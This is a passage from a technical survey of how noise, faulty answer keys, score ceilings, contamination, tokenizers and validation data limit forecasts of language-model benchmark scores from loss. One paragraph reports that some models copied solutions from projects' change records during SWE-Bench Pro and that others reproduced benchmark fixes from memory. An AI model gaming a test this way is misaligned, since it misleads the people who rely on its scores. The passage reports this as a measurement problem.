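| MMLU, full answers | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, answer letters | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

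On most of these tests, seeds matter about half as much as the choice of questions. MMLU with answer letters is an exception, because seeds matter more than the choice of questions there. That could not happen if the seed affected each answer independently, so many answers must have changed together. These models were still near chance on the letter format, and a model that is guessing may favor one letter on thousands of questions. *Olmo 3* reports something similar on the yes-or-no test BoolQ, where models usually switched back and forth between favoring the more common answer and the less common one.

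Models with similar accuracy can also answer individual questions differently. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual questions (Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Only two runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and in both, the loss had spiked during training.

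Loss itself varies a little from run to run. For a model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Apparently either change is enough to send training down a different path, and adding the other makes little difference. Each estimate comes from only five runs. On a curve where accuracy rises by 60 points for each nat that loss falls, a standard deviation of 0.008 nats in loss would add about half a point of variation to accuracy.

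Averaging scores across several tasks cancels much of the random variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a test in which researchers ran the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each time on different text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%, while the average over ten tasks stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%.

Scores also vary between neighboring checkpoints of a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge spanned 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. If the 30 scores were independent and normally distributed, that range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Bhagia and colleagues measured the same standard deviation over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model.

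### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues wanted a cheap way to tell which benchmarks are reliable enough for decisions based on small models. They evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and code, and defined

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / average score

The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, and the noise is the typical fluctuation in one model's score at the end of its training run. Among models with about as much training compute as OLMo 2 13B, the signal on the trivia test TriviaQA was 14% of the average score and the noise was 0.2%, a signal-to-noise ratio of 60. On Social IQa, the signal was 2.0% and the noise 1.2%, so the gap between the best and worst models was less than twice the noise.

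Measuring noise from checkpoints takes almost no extra compute, whereas measuring it from seeds requires more training runs. To check that the checkpoint measurement can substitute for the seed measurement, the researchers trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in seed noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. A benchmark that is noisy in one of these ways is therefore usually noisy in the others, though not necessarily by the same amount.

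The ratio was a good guide to whether small models would rank training datasets in the same order as a larger model. Its correlation with the share of correctly ranked pairs was 0.79, while signal or noise alone had little correlation with that share. The researchers also used a model ladder to predict the 13B target model's scores on all 30 benchmarks. The relative error of these forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the noise in the target model's last 30 checkpoints.

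Noise therefore accounts statistically for about 43% of the differences in error between benchmarks. It may explain less of the error itself. Noise and error are both divided by the model's score, so a benchmark with low scores tends to have high values for both. Noisy benchmarks may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, such as being too difficult for the small models.

### How target noise limits what a test can show

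Let μ be the average score that the target model would get over many equivalent checkpoints, and let e be the random deviation of the checkpoint that the developer actually tests. The measured score is μ + e, so a forecast f has an error of

f − (μ + e) = (f − μ) − e

Even a perfect forecast of μ misses the measured score by e. If e is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a perfect forecast will miss by 0.8 points on average. A forecast that is wrong about μ by a full point could also match the measured score exactly by chance. An observed error of 0.2 points therefore doesn't show that a method is accurate to 0.2 points. Heineman and colleagues conclude that when two benchmarks have similar forecast errors, forecasters should trust the result on the less noisy one.

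When forecast error is split into loss error and translation error, random variation in accuracy at a given loss counts as translation error, even though a better curve could not remove it. The table shows how much of the error this variation could explain for the 13B model. Both columns are percentages of the score.

| Benchmark | Noise in the 13B model's score | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
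| Social IQa | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| PIQA | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| MMLU | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| GSM8K | 3.7% | 38.6% |

On Social IQa and PIQA, the forecasts were about as accurate as a single checkpoint could show. On the other benchmarks, the errors were roughly 5 to 11 times the noise, so most of the error must have come from something other than fluctuations in the target model's scores near the end of training.

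Noise in the small models' scores can also make a forecast less accurate, because extrapolation magnifies it. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and extends it to 100 times the compute of the largest. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Curves with more parameters can be much less stable, as Lourie and colleagues found with irreducible loss.

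Bhagia and colleagues looked for this effect in their ladder study by measuring how much the task loss of the largest of their small models fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. They compared this fluctuation with the error in predicted accuracy when they put the 7B model's true loss into the fitted curve. Across ten benchmarks, the correlation was 0.82 for the 7B model and 0.86 for the 13B model. They suggest that forecasters report this noise alongside a prediction, since they can measure it before anyone trains the large model.

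But the 7B result depends heavily on Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error, at 23.7%. Without it, the correlation across the other nine benchmarks falls to about 0.33, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few points. CommonsenseQA, for example, had a noisier loss than either ARC benchmark but an accuracy error of only 1.0%. The measurement is useful for spotting a benchmark as erratic as Winogrande, but it doesn't reliably rank the rest.

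### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of several checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of each small model, forecast errors for the 13B model fell on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error on GSM8K fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points, and the error on the average of all benchmarks fell from 1.03 to 0.86. The error on ARC-Challenge barely changed, from 8.44 to 8.43, which is further evidence that checkpoint noise did not cause that failure.

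Averaging matters more when researchers compare two similar models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra training stage appeared to improve one model by 2.93 points at a single checkpoint, but averaged over six checkpoints, the model scored 0.28 points lower. In Wang's comparison of two models on 500 software tasks, averaging made a doubtful improvement clear. The difference was 1.7 standard errors at one checkpoint and 3.5 after averaging over five.

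Developers can also average the parameters of several checkpoints and test the merged model. *MaP* (2025) reports that merging four to eight checkpoints made scores rise more steadily during training on most benchmarks. But *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that merged checkpoints also scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones while the learning rate was constant, and that the gap largely closed once the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training. A forecaster who mixed merged and ordinary checkpoints in one curve could therefore introduce an error larger than the noise.

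Another option is to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues sorted MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that using only the top 16 made rankings of training datasets more reliable than using the full test, by 2.6 percentage points. For a large test they generated with a language model, using only six topics improved reliability by 5 points. They suspected that subjects with low ratios contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be expected there by chance. A good forecast for 16 subjects is also of little use to forecasters who need the full MMLU score.

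Adding questions reduces noise, but most of the improvement came within the first thousand or so. The generated test, with more than 30,000 questions, was still noisier than 300 random questions from ARC-Easy. The Olmo 3 developers used the same method to choose their tests. They replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where they could, removed BoolQ, and left a noisy code-prediction test out of their averages but still reported it.

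The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answers. For 1B-parameter models, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP. Small models ranked datasets more accurately on 90% of the benchmarks, and relative forecast errors for the 13B model fell on 73%. On ARC-Challenge, the error fell from 9.7% to 2.1%. But the lower errors are in predicting task loss, which forecasters still have to convert to accuracy.

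## Wrong answer keys, score ceilings and leaked questions

Adding questions and averaging over checkpoints reduces random variation in scores, but it doesn't correct faults in the test. If the answer key is wrong, a better model can lose points for correct answers. Scores can also rise because a model saw the questions during training, even if it doesn't predict ordinary text any better.

### How many questions are faulty

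In an early check of MMLU, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators went through a subset of the questions by hand, labelled each error by type and looked up the original source where they could find it. They found too many errors to ignore, and correcting the benchmark automatically was difficult even with their labels as a guide.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used models to find suspicious questions, because checking by hand is slow. They gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key if that was the only error, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, starts with ten cow stalls and later has twenty.

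The paper removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions and corrected one, a total of 9.0% (95% interval about 6% to 13%), although its introduction gives 5%. It removed only two of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. These counts are minimums, because nobody inspected a faulty question if every model gave the listed answer.

Harder tests can have more faults, since fewer people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts and their own reviewers check each question, with repeated attempts by several models as further evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys.

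Their test results allow a better estimate. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points on text-only questions whose wording or answer the reviewers had revised, and typically by 7 to 10 points on the full text-only set. Dividing the second gain by the first gives 24% to 29%, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect the score. A model that missed all of these but answered every other question correctly would score about 75% on the original exam. The true ceiling may be higher, because some revisions clarified a question without changing its answer. The reviewers also used models' answers as evidence, which could have biased the revisions towards answers that models tend to give.

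In programming benchmarks, the equivalent of a wrong answer key is a faulty test that rejects correct code or accepts incorrect code. SWE-bench asks a model to fix a reported problem in a real software project, then runs tests on the fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) summarizes several audits of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose from 1,699 after three annotators rated each one. OpenAI later reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The Decoder, a news site, applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark, even though OpenAI had reviewed the tasks most likely to be faulty.

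Tests can also be too lenient. When researchers wrote stricter ones for the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, these rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank. If a model truly solves a share s of the tasks, and the tests reject a share e of correct fixes and accept a share f of wrong ones, then

score = s · (1 − e) + (1 − s) · f

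With e = 15% and f = 30%, a model that solves 60% of the tasks scores 63%, so the two faults almost cancel. A model that solves 90% scores 79.5%. A 30-point improvement in ability therefore raises the score by only 16.5 points.

Estimates of how many tasks are faulty vary widely between auditors. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then judged roughly 30% of the tasks to be flawed and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, the pass rate could not exceed 70%, so models must be passing many flawed tasks. The share of faulty tasks therefore does not equal the number of percentage points a perfect model would lose.

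### Fitting a curve to a test with wrong keys

On a multiple-choice test, the effect of wrong keys is easier to calculate. Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong, each question has m options, and the model knows the true answer to a share s of them. On a question with a wrong key, the model gets the point only if it makes the same mistake as the key. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options,

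score = (1 − e) · s + e · (1 − s) / (m − 1)

If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e, while a model that guesses at random among m options still scores 1/m. With four options and 5% of the keys wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 57.7%, and a perfect model scores 95%.

Because the score is a linear function of s, an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy keeps its midpoint and steepness, and only its height changes. The forecast goes wrong if the forecaster assumes the curve rises to 100%, as Bhagia and colleagues did with their invented data point. The fit can then match the small models' scores only with the wrong midpoint and steepness.

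Suppose the true curve starts at 25%, rises to 95%, and has a midpoint of 0.9 bits per byte and a steepness of 6. A forecaster has two small models, with losses of 1.2 and 0.9, and fits a curve through both scores, assuming a ceiling of 100%. The fitted curve has a midpoint of 0.877 and a steepness of 5.82.

| Loss (bits per byte) | True curve, top at 95% | Fitted curve, top at 100% | Error (points) |
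|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 34.9% | 34.9% | 0.0 |
| 1.05 | 45.2% | 45.1% | −0.2 |
| 0.90 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.0 |
| 0.70 | 78.8% | 80.3% | +1.5 |
| 0.50 | 89.2% | 92.5% | +3.3 |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 97.5% | +4.3 |

Testing another small model with a loss of 1.05 would not reveal the mistake, because the two curves differ there by only 0.2 points.

The alternative is to estimate the ceiling from the data. In an appendix, Krajewski and colleagues add a constant E to the formula they use to predict accuracy Q from compute C:

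−ln Q = A / C^α + E

As compute grows, the first term approaches zero and accuracy approaches e^(−E). The formula was fitted to models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested on larger ones. The table gives the results for seven of the twelve benchmarks. WebQS is a set of factual questions, and in LAMBADA the model must predict the last word of a passage.

| Benchmark | Fitted ceiling | Error with ceiling fixed at 100% (points) | Error with fitted ceiling (points) |
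|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 90.3% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 91.2% | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| LAMBADA | 94.7% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Winogrande | 77.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| WebQS | 51.0% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 100% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 100% | 5.6 | 6.4 |

The researchers consider the first three ceilings meaningful but doubt those for Winogrande and WebQS, where the models they fitted still scored far below 100%. In their main fits, they rescale multiple-choice accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. If these ceilings are on that scale, PIQA's corresponds to an unrescaled accuracy of about 95% and HellaSwag's to about 93%.

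The new constant accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers also changed the fitting algorithm, which is why the error on ARC-Easy fell even though its fitted ceiling stayed at 100%. A low forecast error does not mean the fitted ceiling is correct. On WebQS, the error fell to 0.3 points with a ceiling that is probably far too low, because the largest models did not score close enough to it for the mistake to matter.

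### When scores approach the ceiling

Near the top of the curve, a large drop in loss barely changes the score. On the true curve in the example, reducing the loss from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 18.8 points, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 4.0, and reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 1.3. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 93% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the 1.3-point gain would be hard to detect.

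Score ceilings make forecasts look better than they are. If every strong model scores between 92% and 95%, a forecaster can predict the next strong model's score to within a few points without knowing anything else about it. Developers also tend to attribute the last few errors to faulty questions and stop using the test. But after cleaning fifteen benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found that on most of them no model scored 100%. When asked to name the second of two events in one type of question, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

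A stricter scoring rule can separate models again. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four closely related questions. They tested 18 models six times on each question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They then estimated the chance that a model would answer every question in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. This chance averaged 85.8% for the same five models.

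Under this rule, a single failure can reduce a model's score for a family to a third. If the model fails one question on one of its six tries and always gets the other three questions right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries avoid the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given a consistency of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. It reached 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A forecaster therefore can't calculate consistency from average accuracy.

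Wrong keys also lower scores more under consistency scoring. If a share e of the keys is wrong, a perfect model would be marked right on all four questions in only (1 − e)⁴ of the families, or 81.5% if e is 5%. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 families in a quality check, and a later review by another model suggested that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be defensible. The remaining failures are mostly real, but they probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

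Pretraining loss also does not determine consistency. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 63.1% to 80.5% when the researchers let it reason for longer, although its pretraining loss stayed the same.

### Leaked questions

If a model has memorized the answers to a share c of a test, and would otherwise have scored s, then its score is

s + c · (1 − s)

A model that would otherwise score 60% on a benchmark scores 64% if it has memorized a tenth of the answers. Its general loss does not fall correspondingly, because a thousand questions of 100 tokens each make up only a hundred-millionth of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, and the text on which developers measure loss should not contain the questions. The model therefore lies above the curve on a plot of score against general loss.

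A leak lowers task loss, because the model becomes almost certain of the answers it memorized, but the curve converts the lower loss into the wrong score. For example, a model might have a task loss of 0.9 bits per byte and a score of 62.5%, on an S-curve that rises to 100% with a steepness of 6. If it memorizes a fifth of the answers and their loss falls to zero, its average loss drops to 0.72. The curve then predicts a score of 81%, but the model scores only 70%, because it is no better at the other questions.

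A model that memorizes wrong answer keys can score above the ceiling they would otherwise impose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Models can also find answers during a test. The Decoder reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

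The most direct check for leaks is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. If every model does worse by about the same amount, the new questions are probably harder. If only some models do worse, leakage is more likely. Small leaks are hard to detect this way. If a model scores about 80% on both the old and new tests, and each has 1,000 questions, the difference between its scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues published only 28 of their 136 families and kept the rest private, so a similar comparison will be possible if the public questions end up in training data.

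### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score without leaking questions by training the model on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers add instructions and answers to the pretraining data or rewrite documents as questions and answers. Others choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results.

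To measure the effect, they compared 56 models without post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c₀) + θ · N

Here r is chance level, C is training compute and c₀ is the point where accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

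The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same additional data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the generations became small and statistically insignificant.

Memorized questions probably do not explain the MMLU gap. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the program scored full answers, but a large one when the same questions listed options by letter. On MMLU, the gap disappeared with full answers. This also makes it unlikely that the gap arose because newer models had a lower loss for the same compute, since a lower loss should have helped in both formats. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because models learn the kind of mathematics that the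 test measures from the additional data. Newer models may still have been better at mathematics before that training, even though scores were equal afterwards.

A forecast can go wrong if the curve it relies on shifts from one generation of models to the next. Adding older models to fill in the top of a curve, as Meta did with Llama 2, can bring this shift into the fit. The amount of compute at which scores begin to rise can also change. On MMLU, it fell from about 10²² to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the older models on 64,000 multiple-choice examples. A simple trend in compute could then explain 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%.

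They therefore suggest giving small and large models the same task training before fitting a curve. This makes the forecast easier, but it predicts the score of a model with that training, which may not be the model the developer plans to release.

### What precision is left on GSM8K

Suppose a forecaster knows a new model's loss exactly and correctly predicts that it will solve 97% of the sound questions on GSM8K. Vendrow and colleagues count 91% of the questions as sound, so these contribute 0.91 × 97, or 88.3 points, to the score. The other 9 points depend on the faulty questions. The model will lose about 0.3 points to plainly wrong keys, and it can earn the remaining 8.7 only by guessing what the unclear questions were meant to ask.

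Earlier results narrow the range. Leading models scored about 95% in early 2025, so even if they solved every sound question, they must have earned at least 4 points on the faulty ones. If the new model does at least as well on the faulty questions, its score will be between 92.3% and 96.9%. The forecaster's safest prediction is 94.6%, which could be off by up to 2.3 points in either direction. Using the lower fault rate of 5% gives almost the same range, 92.2% to 96.8%.

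Leaked questions add little error when scores are this close to the maximum. If the model has memorized a tenth of the answers, its score rises by only about half a point. But a model that would otherwise score 60% gains 4 points from the same leak. If its developer also trained it for the test, and the forecaster's curve comes from models trained before November 2023, the average shift between the older and newer generations adds another 19 points. The forecast would then be about 23 points too low, even if the forecaster predicted the loss perfectly.

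## Why losses from different developers cannot be compared directly

The forecasts so far put every model's loss on the same axis. That works within one model ladder, but forecasters often need other developers' models to fill in the top of a curve, and outsiders may have only published figures. A model with a reported loss of 2.0 nats isn't necessarily better than another developer's model with a reported loss of 2.2, because the developers may have used different tokenizers, measured the loss on different text or trained on different data. A change of units largely corrects for the different tokenizers, and anyone who can run the models can test them all on the same text. Differences in training data still matter even when the loss is measured carefully.

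### Tokenizers and bits per byte

A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. Loss per token therefore depends partly on how much text a token covers. Bits per byte corrects for this:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

L is the loss in nats per token, and dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.00 nats with tokens that average 4.0 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.20 nats on the same text with tokens that average 4.6 bytes. The results are

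2.00 / (0.693 × 4.0) = 0.72 and 2.20 / (0.693 × 4.6) = 0.69

The model with the higher loss per token predicts the text better. Its loss per token is 10% higher, but each of its tokens covers 15% more text, so its total loss on the same text is about 4% lower.

Real tokenizers can differ much more than this. *Parameter Golf* (2026), which analyzes a competition for compact language models, describes one tokenizer that averages about 2.4 bytes per token and another that averages 3.7. The competition's starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte, which is 2.04 nats per token with the shorter tokens but would be 3.14 with the longer ones. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found that, in models of molecules, the SELFIES notation had the lowest loss per token but a higher loss per molecule than the older SMILES notation, because SELFIES needs about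 155 tokens per molecule and SMILES needs 47.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although researchers often describe it that way. In the paper's example, an untrained model that gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability scores log₂ V divided by the bytes per token. The two tokenizers in *Parameter Golf* have 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, with 2.4 and 3.7 bytes per token, so untrained models would score 10/2.4 = 4.2 and 13/3.7 = 3.5 bits per byte. The second score is lower, and therefore better, only because that model's vocabulary contains more of the strings that are common in text.

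Subtracting the untrained score would remove this head start, but two models whose probabilities match for every text could then get different scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric avoids both problems and also gives its best score only to the true distribution of text. Bits per byte is therefore the better metric for comparing how well models predict text, despite the head start.

However, a model with fewer bits per byte can still score worse on a benchmark. The same researchers examined 85 versions of one network, trained with different tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. They compared each version's score on a benchmark with its bits per byte on that benchmark's problems and answers. If fewer bits always meant a proportionally higher score, the correlation would be −1. It was −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 on HumanEval and +0.02 on BLiMP, a grammar test. Noise explains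 some of the weakness of these correlations, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs, but BLiMP had the weakest correlation even though its scores were the least noisy.

On multiple-choice tests, part of the reason lies in how the score depends on the wrong options. The probability of the correct answer equals the total probability of all the listed options multiplied by the correct option's relative probability, so

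−ln p_correct = −ln(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) − ln q_correct

Accuracy depends only on the relative probabilities of the listed answers, but the loss also depends on their total probability. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured both terms in 49 models on four benchmarks, in both answer formats. In every case, they estimated that more than half of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the total. Changing the tokenizer mostly affected how likely a model was to write any of the listed answers, rather than which one was most likely.

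### The text on which developers measure loss

Some text is much easier to predict than other text. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters, converted to read single bytes, scored about 1.00 bits per byte on Chinese, 0.55 on English and 0.19 on code. The same model would score 0.51 on a validation set of 90% English and 10% code, and 0.37 on one split evenly between the two.

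A validation set can also favor one model. The converted model's loss on English was 0.04 bits per byte lower than the original's, but the test text came from the same distribution as the converted model's new training data, which the original was not trained on. The researchers therefore do not interpret the lower loss as greater ability. Most developers measure loss on text held out of their own training data, so most published losses include this advantage.

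Measuring every model on the same text makes their losses comparable only if that text doesn't resemble one model's training data more than another's. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. They plotted the models' benchmark scores, including scores on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, against loss on C4 and then against loss on code in 100 programming languages.

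| Benchmark | Better training data at equal loss on C4 | Better training data at equal loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA | RedPajama | C4 |

Both plots show the same benchmark scores, and only the horizontal axis differs. The plots probably look different because RedPajama includes source code while C4 has very little. A model trained on RedPajama can reach a given loss on code while it is still weak at English, so a model trained on C4 with the same loss on code has usually learned more about everything else.

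A single developer can run into the same problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the Russian company Yandex ranked its experimental models by validation loss and again by average benchmark score. When Yandex measured loss on documents held out of its training data, the two rankings had only 42% agreement. If that is the share of pairs in the same order, it is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 87% with selected web pages, 93% with benchmark text and 94% with selected code. The higher figures are partly due to selection, because Yandex chose the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks. The choice of validation data also raised the learning rate that Yandex's scaling law recommended from 0.00051 to about 0.00082.

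A single loss on one text is therefore a poor basis for comparing models from different developers. Separate losses on web text, code, mathematics and other languages would at least show when a model is ahead on only one of them.

### A law that links losses on different data

Suppose two developers train models of the same size on the same number of tokens, but one uses web text and the other uses code. Each measures loss on its own kind of text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found that a shifted power law links the two losses:

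L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses on each kind of text, and K and κ are constants fitted to pairs of models. The law applies to the reducible losses, so it subtracts E₀ before taking the power and adds E₁ afterwards. If κ is 1, halving one reducible loss halves the other.

The researchers trained 528 models, 88 on each of six collections, including general web text, mathematics and code. κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so when the reducible loss on one collection halved, the reducible loss on another fell to between 46% and 54% of its previous value. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. The curves predicted the losses of models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times as much compute as any model in the fit.

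A similar law links a model's loss on its own training distribution to its loss on other text. In this law, E₁ is the lowest loss on the new text that any model trained on the original data could reach, and it can be high. As models trained on web text improved, their loss on code fell more and more slowly, towards a limit well above the loss of models trained on code.

The law lets a developer predict loss on new data after training only a few models on it. Using 88 models trained on an old collection and eight trained on a new one, the researchers translated the old scaling law into a new one that explained about 99% of the variation in loss on the new collection. Scaling laws fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 98%. An outside forecaster can rarely make this translation, because it requires pairs of models trained on the two collections.

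The experiments also show how much the training data matter. When the researchers assumed that a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on a new dataset would have the same task loss as one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational content, the average error was 9.2% on HellaSwag and 24.8% on ARC-Easy. The better of two translation methods based on the power law reduced these errors to 1.2% and 10.2%. The researchers suspect that poor estimates of irreducible loss caused many of the method's failures.

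### Which differences between models matter

All of those models had the same architecture and training recipe, but real developers also differ in both. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested these differences using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier token directly. The main versions had about 420 million parameters. The training data were FineWeb-Edu, C4 or The Pile (a mixed collection of text) with its copyrighted parts removed. The researchers also included published models from other developers.

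For each combination, they plotted average task loss on a set of benchmarks against validation loss and fitted the shifted power law. Then they changed one thing, such as the architecture, and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, with loss measured in bits per byte, made little difference, and switching from Llama to Mamba made very little. Model size, the length of text a model could process at once, the learning rate and other optimizer settings had almost no effect.

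The table compares the larger models after about 8 billion tokens of training. The averages cover five validation sets and five benchmarks.

| Training data | Model | Average validation loss | Average task loss | Task loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
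| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average validation loss, 3.58, but their average task losses differed by 0.74. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data differed in average task loss by at most 0.16. The models trained on The Pile had the lowest validation loss but a much higher task loss than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The better dataset also depended on the task. The Llama model trained on C4 did much worse on MMLU than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, but slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA.

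### When equal loss means equal ability

These results suggest that two models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same ability, whatever their size or architecture. Lourie and colleagues call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and warn that it no longer holds if the data changes. They also tested it on several easy benchmarks, where models with two different transformer designs followed a common trend from loss to accuracy.

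Losses can still be comparable when some models repeat the same training documents or add paraphrases of them. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained once on a set of documents with others trained on the same documents up to 64 times, or on the documents plus paraphrases. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, plotted against validation bits per byte, followed a single curve for all the models. The models had at most 600 million parameters, and averaging over benchmarks can hide differences on individual tasks.

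The rule is only approximate, even in the experiments that support it best. On held-out FineWeb-Edu text, the Mamba and Llama models trained on that collection both had a loss of 2.90, but their losses on the ARC-Easy answers were 5.27 and 5.73. Some published models also fell on a different curve from otherwise similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect weight tying, the use of the same parameters to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

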